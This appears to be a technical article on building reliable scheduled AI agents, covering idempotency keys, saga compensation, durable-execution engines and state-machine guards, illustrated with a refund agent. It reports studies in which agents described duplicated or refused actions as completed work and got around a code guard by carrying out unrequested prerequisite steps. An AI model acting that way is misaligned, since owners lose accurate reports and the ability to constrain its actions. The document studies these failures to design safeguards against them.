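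If the service has a lookup but no key, checking the lookup first usually helps. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) found that agents which only retried often repeated actions that had already succeeded, and that a check before each retry reduced this. However, the check must be able to detect the earlier action's effect. In Li's tests, the strongest models duplicated writes less often when no lookup existed (13%) than when one did (28% to 31%). They asked the human operator for help in 87% of episodes without a lookup, but when they had one, they relied on its result, which could miss a late request.

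Without a key or a lookup, the designer has to choose which error to accept for each action. A second email asking for a photo of the vase is a small annoyance, so the harness can resend it. A second $40 payment costs money, so the harness should leave the intention open, block further attempts, and ask the owner to check the bank statement. This delays one refund, and the owner will see few such requests at a realistic crash rate.

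Automatic retries in lower layers can defeat these safeguards. Many network libraries resend a timed-out request without reporting it, and some workflow engines retry failed steps by default. When Li added such retries beneath the model, the share of episodes in which the agent did everything exactly once fell from 72% to 50%. For a payment without a key, the developer should turn automatic retries off.

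The model's own report can't replace these records, because it may give the owner no reason to check for duplicates. In the episodes where Li's agents had duplicated something, they reported the task as completed 90% of the time, and 80% of the time they also listed nothing as uncertain.

### Undoing an action with a second one

Some errors can be corrected afterwards. Garcia-Molina and Salem (1987), in *SAGAS*, worked out how to do this for database jobs that run for hours or days. A *saga* splits a long job into steps T1, T2, ..., Tn, and every step that might need undoing has a compensating step, C1, C2 and so on. The system guarantees one of two histories. Either all the steps finish, or the system runs

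T1, T2, ..., Tj, Cj, ..., C2, C1

for some j smaller than n, which means that it undoes the finished steps in reverse order. If the shop sends replacements, T1 might reserve a lamp in the warehouse, T2 book a courier, and T3 email the customer. If the courier booking fails, C1 releases the lamp. The email comes last because nothing can unsend it.

Compensation reverses a step's effect with a new action instead of restoring the earlier state. In the paper's airline example, cancelling a seat subtracts one from the current number of reservations, because restoring the old number would erase every booking that other passengers had made in the meantime. The paper's system also logs each command before acting on it, much like the refund agent's record of intentions, so that after a crash it can work out which steps still need undoing. In a database, though, the system can find out after a crash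 whether a step took effect, while the harness has no such way to check when a payment provider offers no lookup.

Compensating for an action is dangerous when it is unclear whether the action happened. Suppose it is unclear whether the lamp refund went through, and the harness charges the customer $40 to cancel a possible duplicate refund. If the refund never happened, the customer has now paid $80 for a broken lamp. Trofimov and Novikov call this an orphaned compensation and list it with duplicated and missing payments as the three errors an agent can make by acting on an uncertain result. The harness should establish what happened before compensating. The compensating charge also needs its own intention and key, since a process can die partway through that charge too.

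Even a successful correction can leave harm behind. The customer may already have spent the extra money, or may refuse the charge. Li still counts an action as a duplicate if the agent later reverses it. Agents also rarely clean up unprompted. In AppWorld, the damage remained at the end of the run in 49 of 51 recoveries that included a harmful action. Compensating steps can fail too, and Garcia-Molina and Salem then rely on a programmer to fix the error by hand. They write that this is "definitely not an elegant solution, but it is a practical one". In a small shop, the owner makes the repair.

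### Repeated work that wastes time

Agents also repeat steps that have no outside effect, such as reading the same file or investigating the same complaint. In 2025, Cemri and colleagues studied failures in systems of several cooperating agents. *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) describes their collection as more than 1,600 recorded runs from seven frameworks, sorted into 14 types of failure. *From LLM Reasoning to Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) reports that an early version of the list included unnecessary repetition. Newer models still repeat steps. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) applied the same categories to its own agents and found that step repetition was the most common failure for all three models it compared, with 86 instances for GPT-OSS-120B and 36 for Gemini 3 Flash.

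With Gemini 3 Flash, repetition appeared in 71% of the successful runs and 59% of the failed ones, so it is not always a fault and may sometimes be a normal part of exploring a problem. These figures cover only repeats within a run. How often a new run redoes the work of an earlier one depends largely on what the state file passes on.

Retrying an action that cannot succeed is a clearer waste. In one test from *CRM-Agent-Bench* (2026), Grok 4.6 had to report an order's status and made the same failing login call 18 times, even though the lookup needed no login. During the loop it also fetched the right answer, "Delivered", but did not report it before the ten-minute limit. *ChromaFlow* (2026) notes that retrying helps with temporary faults, but if a file is missing or a command always fails, another attempt uses up the budget and gives the model no new evidence.

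When an agent runs on a schedule, each new run can repeat an action that has already failed. If a customer's card account has closed and the provider rejects the refund, an agent that runs every half hour could call the model and fail 48 times a day. The state file should therefore store the number of attempts and the last error with each open item. The harness can then retry a refund half an hour after a network fault, but refer a closed account to the owner immediately.

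Repeating an alert is worse than wasting work but less serious than repeating an action with a real side effect. An agent that watches servers may find the same full disk in every run and send 48 messages about it in a day, until people stop reading them. Checking new alerts against the saved text of the last one is unreliable because the model may word the next one differently. A key such as `disk-full/server-3/2026-12-04` limits the agent to one message a day about that disk, but it hides a second incident if someone clears the disk at noon and it fills up again by evening. The key should therefore identify the incident. The harness can open a numbered incident when the disk passes 90% full, send one alert for that number, and close the incident when the disk drops below 80%.

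## Workflow engines that record each step and replay it

The refund harness saves an intention before each payment and an outcome after it. A task with many outside calls needs both records for every call, and a developer who writes the code for this by hand can easily miss one. Workflow engines, such as the open-source system Temporal, keep these records for the whole program, which engineers call *durable execution*. *Long-horizon agents and durable execution* (Prakash, 2026) describes it as an emerging pattern for agents whose tasks last days or weeks. Its example is an agent that orders parts for a manufacturer. The agent gets quotes from suppliers, waits two days for a manager to approve the price, places the order, and waits three weeks for the goods. In that time its process may restart, and messages may arrive late, twice or not at all.

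The developer writes the task as an ordinary program, called a *workflow*, and marks each call to the outside world as a step. The engine adds the result of each step to the end of an *event log* and never removes entries. After a crash, a new process *replays* the workflow by running the program again from the top and using the recorded results of finished steps instead of repeating them. Real work resumes at the first step without a recorded result.

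### A refund before and after a crash

Written as a workflow, the lamp refund has five steps:

```
refund(ticket):
    message = step("read", mailbox.read, ticket)
    claim   = step("judge", model.judge, message)
    if claim.verdict != "broken": return
    payment = step("pay", provider.refund, claim.unit)
    step("close", tickets.close, claim.unit, payment)
    step("email", mail.confirm, ticket, claim.unit)
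```

TanStack's *Replay and resume* explains that at each step, the engine searches the log for an entry with the step's name. If it finds one, it returns the recorded result without running the step. If not, it runs the step, appends the result to the log and returns it.

Suppose the process dies at 9:31, just after the engine has logged the payment.

| Step | Log at the crash | What the new process does | Log at the end |
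|---|---|---|---|
| read | "My lamp arrived broken" | Takes the message from the log | Unchanged |
| judge | broken, `lamp-1` | Takes the verdict from the log, with no model call | Unchanged |
| pay | $40, payment R-88 | Takes the payment number from the log and pays nothing | Unchanged |
| close | No entry | Closes the request | closed |
| email | No entry | Writes to the customer | sent |

The new process starts with nothing in memory, and nobody has to specify where it should resume. When it reaches the fourth step, the variables `message`, `claim` and `payment` hold the same values as before the crash.

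Temporal's log contains more than results. Temporal's *Event History walkthrough with the Python SDK* follows a pizza shop's program that looks up the distance to the customer, waits 30 minutes and sends a bill. For each outside call, Temporal logs that it scheduled the call, that a process started it and that it finished. It also logs the start and end of the wait, so a crash does not restart the 30 minutes. It does not log the total price, because the program can add it up again. If a process dies partway, Temporal waits 10 seconds by default and then schedules the work again, so the lamp's buyer would not have to wait for the 10:00 run.

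The log can be simple. A small engine described in morling.dev's *Building durable execution engine with sqlite* keeps it in one database table with a row for each step. Temporal stores its logs in a separate service, whereas DBOS, another engine, uses the application's own Postgres database. If the shop's ticket list is in that database, one transaction can close the request and log the step.

A card payment still can't be part of a database transaction, so the process can die after the money has moved but before the engine logs the result. Replay then finds no result for `pay` and sends the refund again. Temporal's log would show only that the payment had been scheduled, because Temporal doesn't log the start of a call until the call has ended. DBOS's *Durable Execution for Building Crashproof AI Agents* promises "no duplicate refunds, no lost state" in a refund process, which is true only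 if the engine logged the payment in time or the provider recognizes the repeat by its idempotency key. The two attempts may also overlap, since Temporal gives no hard guarantee that earlier attempts at a step have ended when a new one starts, according to the design guide *Temporal Schedules*.

### Why the code around the steps must be deterministic

Replay works only if the program reaches the same steps in the same order every time. Temporal calls a workflow deterministic if the same input always produces the same requests to the engine in the same order. The walkthrough includes a program that breaks this rule. It imports sales data, draws a random number, sleeps for four hours if the number is at least 50, and then writes a report. On the first run it draws 84 and sleeps. On replay it draws 14, skips the sleep and requests the report, but the log has a timer at that point. The engine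 cannot match the two, so replay stops.

Reading the clock can have the same effect, for instance if a program takes one branch before noon and another after. Engines therefore provide their own clock and random numbers and log the values the program received.

A different problem is that side effects outside a step can repeat even without a crash. According to AWS's *Determinism during replay*, a durable function runs from the top every time Amazon's cloud resumes it, including after an ordinary wait, and all code outside the steps runs again. Suppose a program emails the customer outside any step, then waits for a photo and later for the owner's approval. The customer gets the email three times, once on the first run and once after each wait.

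Model calls vary more than clocks do, and Temporal lists them among the operations that belong in recorded steps. Suppose the developer calls the model directly in `refund`, outside any step. If the model's answer on replay is that the customer merely dislikes the lamp, the program returns early, and the engine reports a mismatch because the log contains a payment at that point. But the model might instead name `lamp-1` the first time and `lamp-2` on replay. Temporal matches a logged call by its type and ID, not by its inputs, so it would return the recorded payment for the first lamp, and the program would then close the request for the second. No error would appear, and if the second lamp is also broken, the harness will not refund it.

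When the engine records the model call as a step, every replay gets the answer "broken, `lamp-1`" from the log. This removes the cause of the duplicate transfers in *ACRFence*, where a restored agent rewrote its bank transfer with a different reference number. It only works if the engine saves the answer before the payment starts, and not every engine does.

Nobody can predict which tools the model will choose, but once its answers are in the log, the program follows the same choices on every replay. DBOS's *AI Agents Do Weird Things (and what to do about it)* describes this as letting workflows "remember" what an agent chose. DBOS says this also helps with debugging, since the owner can look up the prompt and state that came before a bad payment.

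### New code under a waiting task

Crashes are rare, but a shop may change its program every week, and a task that waits for days will often be asleep when that happens. Suppose the vase refund is a workflow that requests a photo on Friday and sleeps until Monday. On Saturday a developer adds a new first step that looks up the customer's earlier refunds. On Monday the program starts again from the top and reaches the lookup first, but the first entry in the log is the photo request.

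By default, Temporal treats such a mismatch as a temporary failure and retries the workflow until somebody corrects the code. This keeps the shop's money safe, but the vase's buyer hears nothing in the meantime, and the owner may not notice the problem.

According to Temporal's documentation, a developer can usually change the length of a timer or the inputs to a step safely, but adding, removing or reordering steps needs a plan for workflows already underway. Temporal recommends keeping the old program running beside the new one, so that each workflow finishes on the code it started with. The alternative, patching, keeps both versions of the changed part in one program. Before releasing a change, a developer can also use the *replay test* in Temporal's *Develop code that durably executes*, which runs the new code against the logs of earlier workflows and reports any that no longer match.

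These tools preserve the sequence of steps, but they can keep a running workflow from following a new policy. If the owner bans refunds for broken lamps by adding a line of code, a workflow that started earlier will finish on the old code, without the ban. If the owner changes the prompt or the model, finished model calls keep their logged answers and only later calls use the new version, so one refund can depend on decisions by two different models. A rule that has to take effect immediately should be stored as data that the program reads in a separate step just before it pays.

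### Checkpoints instead of replay

*Checkpointing* saves a snapshot of the program's state after each step, and recovery loads the latest snapshot instead of running the program from the beginning. The refund agent's state file is a simple checkpoint.

LangGraph, a library from LangChain, has the developer define an agent as a graph of nodes, each containing some code. It runs the nodes in steps and saves a snapshot when every node in a step has finished. LangChain's *Checkpointers* lists four snapshots for a graph that runs node A and then node B. The first is empty, the second holds the user's input, and the third and fourth hold the state after A and after B. Each snapshot also lists the nodes to run next. If the process fails during B, LangGraph loads the snapshot taken after A and starts B again.

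Because A doesn't run again, its code doesn't have to be deterministic, and a developer can rewrite it while the task waits. Renaming B would cause problems, though, because the waiting snapshot contains B's name. A person can read a snapshot more easily than a long log. The owner can also edit the state, and LangGraph saves the edit as a new snapshot without changing the old one.

The disadvantage of a snapshot is that it doesn't record progress inside a node. Restate's *Why checkpointing is not production grade durable execution* gives the example of a tool that calls an API, sends an email and writes to a database. If the process dies after the email, recovery repeats all three calls. Restate sells a competing engine, but LangChain's own documentation, *Durable execution*, confirms that a resumed graph starts at the beginning of the node where it stopped, not at the same line of code.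 LangChain recommends wrapping each side effect in a *task*, whose result LangGraph saves separately and reuses. A node made of tasks then recovers much as a Temporal workflow does, and the code outside the tasks must also be deterministic.

A node also restarts from the beginning when it resumes after pausing to ask a person something. If a node pays for the first lamp and then asks the owner to approve the second, it will pay for the first lamp again when the owner answers, unless the payment is a task or carries a key.

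A setting controls when LangGraph saves its snapshots. In "exit" mode, it saves only when the graph stops, so a crash loses all the work since the last save. In "async" mode, it saves while the next step runs. In "sync" mode, the Python version finishes saving before the next step starts. The JavaScript version lets later steps start before the save finishes, and LangChain warns that a crash can still lose recent snapshots.

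For a refund, this could cost $40. If the model chooses `lamp-1` and the payment goes out, but the process dies before the snapshot with that answer is saved, LangGraph has to call the model again after the restart. If the model now chooses `lamp-2`, the harness looks up the key for the second lamp. The provider has no record of that key, so it issues a second refund and the customer receives $80 in total.

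If a scheduled agent's 10:00 run opens the 9:30 run's saved thread and passes in new input, LangGraph starts from the graph's entry point instead of finishing the interrupted work. To continue that work, the harness has to pass an empty input. "Replay" also has almost the opposite meaning in LangGraph, where it runs every node after a chosen snapshot again, including model calls and requests to other services. An owner who replays Friday's refund to study it could issue the refund again.

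Cloudflare leaves more of the recovery to the developer. Its documentation page *Long-running Agents*, which shares its title with Osmani's article, describes a program that saves snapshots wherever the developer chooses. After a crash, Cloudflare calls a recovery function in which the developer has specified what to do with the snapshot. The page also explains how to recover a model call that a crash interrupts. With OpenAI's interface, the program can save the response's ID and collect the finished answer later without using extra tokens. With Anthropic's, the program keeps the partial text and asks the model to continue.

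Earendil's *Pi Durable* (2026), an experimental framework for building agents, resends an interrupted model request. It repeats an interrupted tool call only if the call is safe to repeat, and otherwise tells the model about the interruption. Telling the model is reasonable for a half-finished file edit. For a payment, it leaves the model to decide whether to retry, which Li's tests showed is risky while the original request may still be in progress.

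Developers can also combine the two designs. Temporal's *LangGraph integration* runs each node of a LangGraph agent either as a recorded Temporal step or directly in the workflow. A node that runs directly in the workflow must be deterministic.

### A new workflow for each run, or one that sleeps

A developer can build the half-hourly refund agent on Temporal in two ways. A schedule can start a new workflow every 30 minutes, or a single workflow can check the mailbox, sleep for 30 minutes and repeat. Temporal's *Schedule* describes a schedule as independent of the workflows it starts.

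| | New workflow for each run | One workflow that sleeps |
|---|---|---|
| State between runs | The last successful result, or a separate state file | The program's own variables |
| Changing the state from outside | Only through a separate file or database | By sending the workflow a message |
| Running at 3 p.m. on Wednesdays | Built in | The program has to compute the wait |
| Size of the log | Starts from zero at each run | Grows until the workflow trims it |
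| New code | Applies from the next run | Must match the log so far |

When workflows run on a schedule, each can read the result of the most recent successful one, up to about 2 MiB. A failed workflow does not overwrite that result, which protects good state from a bad run but can also hide a payment. If the 9:30 workflow pays the lamp refund and then fails because the email step runs out of retries, the 10:00 workflow receives the 9:00 result, which doesn't include the refund. The 9:30 log contains the payment, but the 10:00 workflow replays only its own log. Durable execution protects work within one workflow, so the shop still needs a record that all its workflows share.

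One long workflow avoids this problem because its variables persist across the sleeps. It can run indefinitely, according to Temporal's *Events and Event History*, but Temporal ends a workflow whose log passes 51,200 events. Temporal's *Workflow Execution limits* also lists a 50 MB limit on the log, with warnings starting at 10,240 events or 10 MB.

An outside call adds three events to the log and a timer adds two. If every run makes five outside calls to pay one refund and sets one timer, it adds 17 events. At 48 runs a day, that is 816 events, and the log is full after about two months. Temporal also logs its own scheduling events, so the log would fill sooner than that. The log can reach its 50 MB size limit much earlier, because it includes the inputs to each step. OpenClaw estimated that a heartbeat with its full conversation takes about 100,000 tokens, which is roughly 400 kB of text.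 With 48 model calls of that size a day, the log would reach 50 MB in less than three days.

The workflow therefore has to restart itself before it reaches the limit. Temporal's *Continue-As-New Pattern* ends the current workflow and starts a new one under the same ID, in a single operation, with an empty log. Only what the program passes as arguments carries over. For the refund agent, those would be the mailbox position, the handled refunds, the open items and the day's spending. These arguments do the same job as a state file, so the developer must still decide what belongs in them and give them a version number.

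Temporal lists restarting a workflow before it has read all its messages as a common mistake, because the restart discards the unread ones. The owner's noon message about broken lamps could be lost this way, and the 12:30 check would keep refunding the lamps. Before restarting, the program has to read all waiting messages and pass any it hasn't dealt with to the next run.

*Temporal Schedules* recommends a schedule for almost all recurring work, and a long workflow when people or programs need to read or change the state between runs. The refund agent's owner does want to change the state, but a state file or database row allows that too. A schedule seems better here, mainly because of code changes. A scheduled run lasts a few minutes, so new code rarely has to replay a half-finished log, while a workflow that sleeps for months has one at every release. A request that must wait three days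 for a photo can stay in the state file as an open item, or get its own workflow, which ends when the request does.

### A session log outside the harness

Vercel's *Making every harness durable*, from October 2026, explains why an agent still needs a log even if it runs on one machine that never shuts down. A virtual machine with a permanent disk keeps the agent's files, but it doesn't automatically record which model and tool calls finished, and it doesn't resume an interrupted turn. Vercel's software adds a log of completed results to existing coding agents, including Codex and Claude Code.

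Anthropic first ran its hosted agents in a single container, a design it later abandoned. According to Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* (2026), the container held the harness, the session record and the *sandbox*, where the model runs code and edits files. If the container failed, the session was lost. If it hung, engineers could not tell whether the cause was a bug in the harness, a network fault or a dead container. They could have opened a shell inside the container to investigate, but it often held users' data as well.

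The new design separates the session, the harness and the sandbox. The session is an append-only log stored outside the other two, and the harness writes events to it as it works. If the harness dies, a new one starts with the session's ID, fetches the log and continues from the last event. If the sandbox dies, the harness reports a failed tool call to the model, which can retry in a new sandbox. Anthropic's post does not discuss what happens if an outside call succeeds but the harness dies before logging the result. A new harness, like any other program in that position, could not tell from the log whether the call had succeeded.

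After the change, the time from accepting work to the first token of the model's response fell by about 60% at the median and by more than 90% at the 95th percentile. In the old design, every session waited for a container to start before the model could begin, even if the session never used one. In the new design, the model can begin as soon as the harness has the pending events, and the harness starts a sandbox only when the model needs it. Removing that wait, rather than replay, caused the improvement. The external log made it possible to separate the model from the container, but adding a log to an agent that already runs without a container would not produce the same speedup.

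### Durable is not the same as correct

Prakash uses that phrase as the heading for five problems that durable execution leaves to the design of the harness: outcomes the agent does not see, changes in the world while the agent waits, code changes while a task is running, the difference between what the agent keeps and what the model sees, and text that steers the agent.

Replay can preserve a mistake. Suppose the model again mistakes a question about the first refund for a report about the second lamp, and the process dies before the payment. The new process takes the wrong verdict from the log and refunds a lamp that works. Without the log, it would have asked the model again and might have got a better or worse answer. The same applies if a forged email persuaded the model. A developer who wants a second opinion before a payment has to add it to the program as a separate step.

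Some engines replay failures as well. TanStack's engine records the error from a failed step and raises it again on replay. If a refund failed because the payment provider was briefly offline, restarting the workflow won't help. The program gets the recorded error without contacting the provider again.

A workflow can complete even when the customer got the wrong result. If the model wrongly rejects a claim, the `refund` program returns early and the engine marks it as complete, as it does after a payment. The owner would have to read the verdicts to find the error.

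After a long wait, the harness also has to choose which events from the log to put in the model's prompt, since the log may contain thousands. Cloudflare says the program can resend the whole conversation, save a short summary before it goes to sleep, or keep a structured plan that shows which step it has reached. It considers the plan the most robust option. Anthropic's harness can also fetch any part of the session log, such as the few events before a particular action. This is safer than keeping only a summary, because a fact that the harness leaves out of one prompt is still available for the next.

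For the same reason, an engine does little to stop drift. If the agent rewrites its notes in every run, the log keeps each version, and the owner can find the run in which "broken" became "disliked". But the next run normally reads only the latest version.

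## State machines and task lists that limit what a run may do

The `refund` workflow fixes the order of its steps in program code, so it can't pay before the model has judged the claim. In many other agents, the model picks each tool call itself, and if it misreads the situation it may take a step too early or one that should never happen. A *state machine*, which is a fixed set of stages with rules for which may follow which, limits these mistakes. The harness keeps the current stage in the state file, where every run can read it. A *guard* is a condition that code checks before it allows a move from one stage to another.

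### The stages of a refund

A state machine for one refund has a set of stages S, a first stage s₀, a set of final stages F, a set of events E, and a list of allowed moves. Each move is a row (s, e, g, s′). If the refund is in stage s, event e happens and guard g is true, the harness changes the stage to s′. Let x be the data that the guards can read, such as the order records and the day's spending. Then

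next(s, e, x) = s′ if the list has a row (s, e, g, s′) with g(x) true, and s otherwise.

An unlisted move leaves the refund at its current stage. If two rows share a stage and an event, their guards must never both be true, or the result would depend on which row the code reads first.

In the shop's machine, s₀ is `new` and F contains only `closed`. Each machine tracks one unit in an order, such as `order-7731/lamp-1`, so a ticket about two broken lamps needs two machines.

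| Stage | Event | Guard | Next stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| new | The model names the unit the customer is writing about | The unit is on the order and has no earlier refund | claimed |
| new | The model finds no request for a refund | None | closed |
| claimed | The model judges the goods broken | Any photo the agent asked for has arrived | approved |
| claimed | The model judges that the customer merely dislikes the goods | None | closed |
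| approved | The harness is ready to pay | The owner still allows refunds on this product, and the day's total stays within $200 | paying |
| paying | The provider confirms the refund | Key and amount match the saved intention | paid |
| paying | The provider rejects the refund | None | needs a person |
| paying | The request times out, or a new run finds it unfinished | None | outcome unknown |
| outcome unknown | The provider finds the refund | Key and amount match | paid |
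| outcome unknown | The provider finds no refund | The provider still stores the key | paying, with the same key |
| outcome unknown | The provider finds no refund | The key is too old | needs a person |
| paid | The harness emails the customer | None | closed |
| needs a person | The owner approves the refund | The owner has logged in | approved |
| needs a person | The owner refuses it or settles it by hand | The owner has logged in | closed |
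| new, claimed or approved | No other row fits the case | None | needs a person |

The example file gave the vase a stage called `waiting_for_photo`. Here the vase stays in `claimed` with a `check_after` date, which saves a stage.

Eight stages allow 8 × 7 = 56 moves from one stage to a different one, and the table lists 17 of them. The list is short enough that the owner can check some properties by reading it. A refund can enter `paying` only from `approved` or `outcome unknown`, and it can reach `outcome unknown` only from `paying`, so its first payment always follows an approval. A refund in `paid` can move only to `closed`, and it can't leave `closed`, so a confirmed refund can't be paid again. The one gap is that the shop may pay twice if a key expires while the outcome is unknown and the owner then approves the refund, so the owner has to check the bank statement before approving.

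The guard on `approved` checks the owner's current rule, so the noon ban on lamp refunds also stops lamp refunds already underway. A refund that fails this guard stays in `approved`. This works for refunds blocked by the daily cap, because the cap resets overnight. A lamp refund blocked by the ban would stay there forever, so the harness should move it to `needs a person`.

The table restricts paying much more than refusing. The move from `claimed` to `closed` has no guard, so if a lamp is broken and the model wrongly decides that the customer merely dislikes it, no code stops the refusal and the customer loses $40. A shop could send every refusal to a person, but this would give the owner more work.

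### One illegal move at three strengths

Suppose the vase's buyer had written at 9:48 that the photo was attached, but had forgotten to attach it. The refund is in the `claimed` state. The model treats the photo as received and tries to pay the $25 immediately, a move that is not in the table. The result depends on how the harness uses the table.

The weakest way to limit a run is to describe the stage in the prompt. The prompt might say that the vase is in `claimed` and that the agent must not pay before the photo arrives. The model still has a refund tool, and if it calls the tool, the money goes out. *LLM-as-Code* (2026) argues that a rule in a prompt gives only a probability that the model will follow it. This often works for a three-step recipe, but realistic instructions may contain twenty rules that all have to hold at once. *StateAlign* (2026), which tested models of 4 to 14 billion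 parameters, found that agents can break a tool's conditions even after stating them in their own reasoning.

A stronger way is to let the model propose a move and have code check it:

```
propose(item, event):
    for row in table[item.stage, event]:
        if row.guard(item):
            item.stage = row.next
            save(state)
            return "moved to " + row.next
    return "refused: " + reasons(item, event)
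```

The model proposes to pay, but the code finds no row for paying from `claimed`, so the shop keeps the $25. The model receives the reason and can request the photo from the customer again. This works only if the code also checks the payment itself. If it checks only stage changes, the model can pay the customer by calling the refund tool directly and leave the vase in `claimed`, where a later run will find it and may pay again.

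In the strictest arrangement, the harness offers the model only the tools for the current stage. In the `claimed` stage, these might be tools for reading the ticket, writing to the customer and reporting a verdict. The model has no refund tool to call, and if it invents one, the call fails. *The Art of Tool Interface Design* (2025) applied this to a simulated customer-service desk. Until the customer has logged in, the harness hides every tool except those for authentication. Afterwards it can drop the login instructions, which shortens the prompt. *CXBench* (2026), a benchmark for regulated customer service, enforces the order of draft, customer confirmation and submission by leaving the submission tools out of the agent's available actions.

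Hiding tools can also prevent mistakes that a check would otherwise have to block. *ToolChoiceConfusion* (2026) describes an agent that needs to search for a message before acting on it. If the later tools are already available, the agent may call the wrong one, act too early, or take a longer route and use more tokens. The paper proposes showing only the tools for the next step toward the goal. The harness must then identify that step correctly, or the model will lack the tool it needs.

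These limits don't control what the model writes. In the `claimed` state, it can still email the buyer that $25 is on its way. The harness could instead send every statement about money from a template, and only in the `paid` state.

Anthropic's *Prompting best practices* gives developers similar advice. It supplies a system prompt paragraph that tells Claude never to send a payment, but warns that the paragraph "doesn't enforce anything". For agents that must never pay, Anthropic recommends leaving out every payment tool and letting the agent only submit requests for a person to carry out. For agents that are meant to pay, it recommends that a person approve each payment call. The refund harness is looser, since it pays up to $200 a day on the model's verdict. To follow the advice, the shop would add the owner's approval to the guard between `approved` and `paying`, which at 20 tickets a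 day means at most about 20 clicks.

### StateFlow in 2024

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *StateFlow*, applied state machines to language models when GPT-4 was still a leading model. Their machine has stages, a first stage and final stages, as the refund's does. It adds Γ, the set of possible messages, and Ω, a set of functions that each produce one message by calling the model, running a tool or returning a fixed text. The transition rule is

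δ: S × Γ* → S

where Γ* is the whole history of messages so far. On entering a stage, the program runs that stage's functions in order, adds their messages to the history, and uses δ to choose the next stage. It stops at a final stage or after a maximum number of transitions. To choose, δ usually looks for a fixed string, such as "Error" in a tool's output. Where the history is too irregular for that, it asks a model.

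One task was to answer questions about a database by writing SQL queries. The first stage always lists the tables. The model looks at their columns in the Observe stage, writes a query in Solve, and checks and submits the answer in Verify. A failed command leads to the Error stage. The baseline was ReAct, which puts worked examples into one long prompt and has the model alternate between thoughts and actions.

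| Test | Model | ReAct: success, cost | StateFlow: success, cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQL queries | GPT-3.5 | 50.7%, $17.70 | 63.7%, $3.82 |
| SQL queries | GPT-4 | 60.2%, $147 | 69.3%, $36 |
| Shell commands | GPT-4 | 31.5%, $20.40 | 39.0%, $5.02 |
| Household text game | GPT-3.5 | 55.5%, $6.60 | 83.3%, $2.60 |

The savings come mostly from shorter prompts. ReAct's SQL prompt had 2,043 tokens and went to the model at every turn, while the longest instruction for a StateFlow stage had 400.

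Some of the gain on SQL came from a better plan. When Wu and colleagues rewrote the ReAct examples to inspect the tables first, GPT-3.5's success rate rose to 57.7% without any state machine, about half of the improvement. But the same change slightly lowered GPT-4's success rate. They also removed stages one at a time with GPT-3.5. Success fell from 63.7% to 57.8% without Observe, to 58.8% without Error, and only to 62.3% without Verify.

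StateFlow uses its stages mainly to choose the right prompt, so it helps a model that loses track of the task but does little to restrain one that ignores instructions. It also requires someone who understands the task well enough to design the stages, which is easy for refunds but harder for open-ended work.

### How much enforcement helps current agents

Zhang, Kweon and Han (2026), in *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?*, tested each strength of enforcement separately. They gave an agent a procurement plan of, for example, ten steps, and then asked for steps out of order in 44 messages. Some messages were traps in which they asked for a step with missing prerequisites, mentioned a finished step again, or asked about a cancelled one. An episode succeeded only if the agent carried out every eligible request exactly once and did nothing else, except for one repeat that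 the user explicitly ordered.

The agent tracked the task in one of four ways. In the first, it had only the conversation. In the second, it also saw an accurate checklist. In the third, it got an instruction at each turn, such as "already done". In the fourth, it got the same instruction, and code refused any action that broke the rules. The table gives success over 128 episodes with ten-step plans.

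| What the agent had | Qwen3.6-35B | Qwen3-235B | Qwen3-235B, reasoning at each turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation only | 25% | 38% | 80% |
| Accurate checklist | 32% | 55% | 80% |
| Instruction at each turn | 68% | 84% | 88% |
| Instruction and refusal by code | 98% | 98% | 95% |

The checklist's weak result matters for any agent with a state file. In one episode, the user mentioned a finished step again and gave a new order number. The agent wrote that the step was "already marked DONE in the checklist" and then repeated it. The refund agent would make the same mistake if it read that the lamp's state was `paid`, saw a new email about the lamp, and paid the refund again.

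The bottom row is partly a result of the scoring, which counted an agent as having acted if it cited an order code while refusing to act. Under a second scoring that doesn't count these refusals as actions, the difference between instructions and refusals for the 235B model is no longer statistically significant. The larger differences between conversation and instruction don't depend on which scoring is used.

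Stronger models need less help. Working from the conversation alone, DeepSeek V4 Pro with reasoning succeeded in 16 of 32 episodes when the brief didn't say that each step happens only once, and in all 32 when it did. A clear prompt may be enough for a good model on most days. But 32 successes out of 32 are compatible with a failure rate of up to about 9%, and a shop that handles 20 tickets a day would notice a rate far below that.

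Whether refusals help on realistic tasks depends on how often the agent tries something forbidden. Zhang and colleagues compiled the airline rules of τ²-bench, a test with simulated customers, into the same kind of check. The success rate of Qwen3-235B rose from 39% to 54%. The rate for Qwen3.6-35B stayed the same, because it rarely attempted changes the rules forbid.

They also found that the model could get around a block using only permitted calls. When a user asked Qwen3.6-35B for a blocked step, it sometimes carried out the missing prerequisites unasked and then the step itself. The code allowed each call because the stages were in order. Allowing only the step that the user had asked for raised success from 88% to 96%. For the refund agent, this means a guard should check both that the customer's message concerns the unit and that the unit is in the right stage.

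The agent needs to learn about a refusal at once. Otherwise, it may email a customer about a refund that the harness has just blocked. Without a notice in the same turn, Qwen3.6-35B reported 70 of 86 refused actions as finished work. With one, it did so in none of 89 cases.

*LEANGUARD* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) describes a stricter checker built in Lean, a language for proofs that a computer can verify. It allows a tool call only if some rule permits it, every requirement holds, no prohibition applies, and all the checks ran without error. The last condition means a missing order record blocks the call. Rules can refer to earlier events, such as whether the agent read an order before changing it. Like the refund harness, the checker records a call before sending it, so the agent cannot repeat a single-use action while the outcome is unknown. A proof shows that the checker applies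 the rules exactly as they are formally defined, but the rules themselves may still be wrong.

On τ²-bench, five Qwen models made at least 33 calls that broke the rules without the checker and none with it. Average task success was 72.7% without the checker, 68.9% when it returned only a notice that the call had not gone through, and 70.9% when it returned the broken rule and a hint. The result with hints is not significantly different from the result without the checker. A second model, used as a judge, still flagged 6.5% of the episodes with hints for breaking the benchmark's written policy, compared with 9.7% without the checker. Its judgments are only approximate, but rules about tool calls don't cover every requirement in a written policy.

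### Situations without a stage

A state machine handles only the cases its designer anticipated. Suppose the lamp's buyer writes that she would like a new lamp instead of the $40. The table has no stage for a replacement, so an agent limited to its stages cannot order one. An agent with only a prompt might sensibly order the lamp, or it might do something foolish.

Refusing the move is the lesser problem, because the owner can see that the refund is stuck. A worse problem arises if the model picks the closest event when none fits. It could report that the customer dislikes the lamp, since she doesn't want a refund for it. That moves the request to `closed`, and she gets neither the money nor a lamp. The last row of the table is meant to prevent this, but it works only if the model detects that no event fits. The prompt should therefore offer "none of these" as an ordinary answer.

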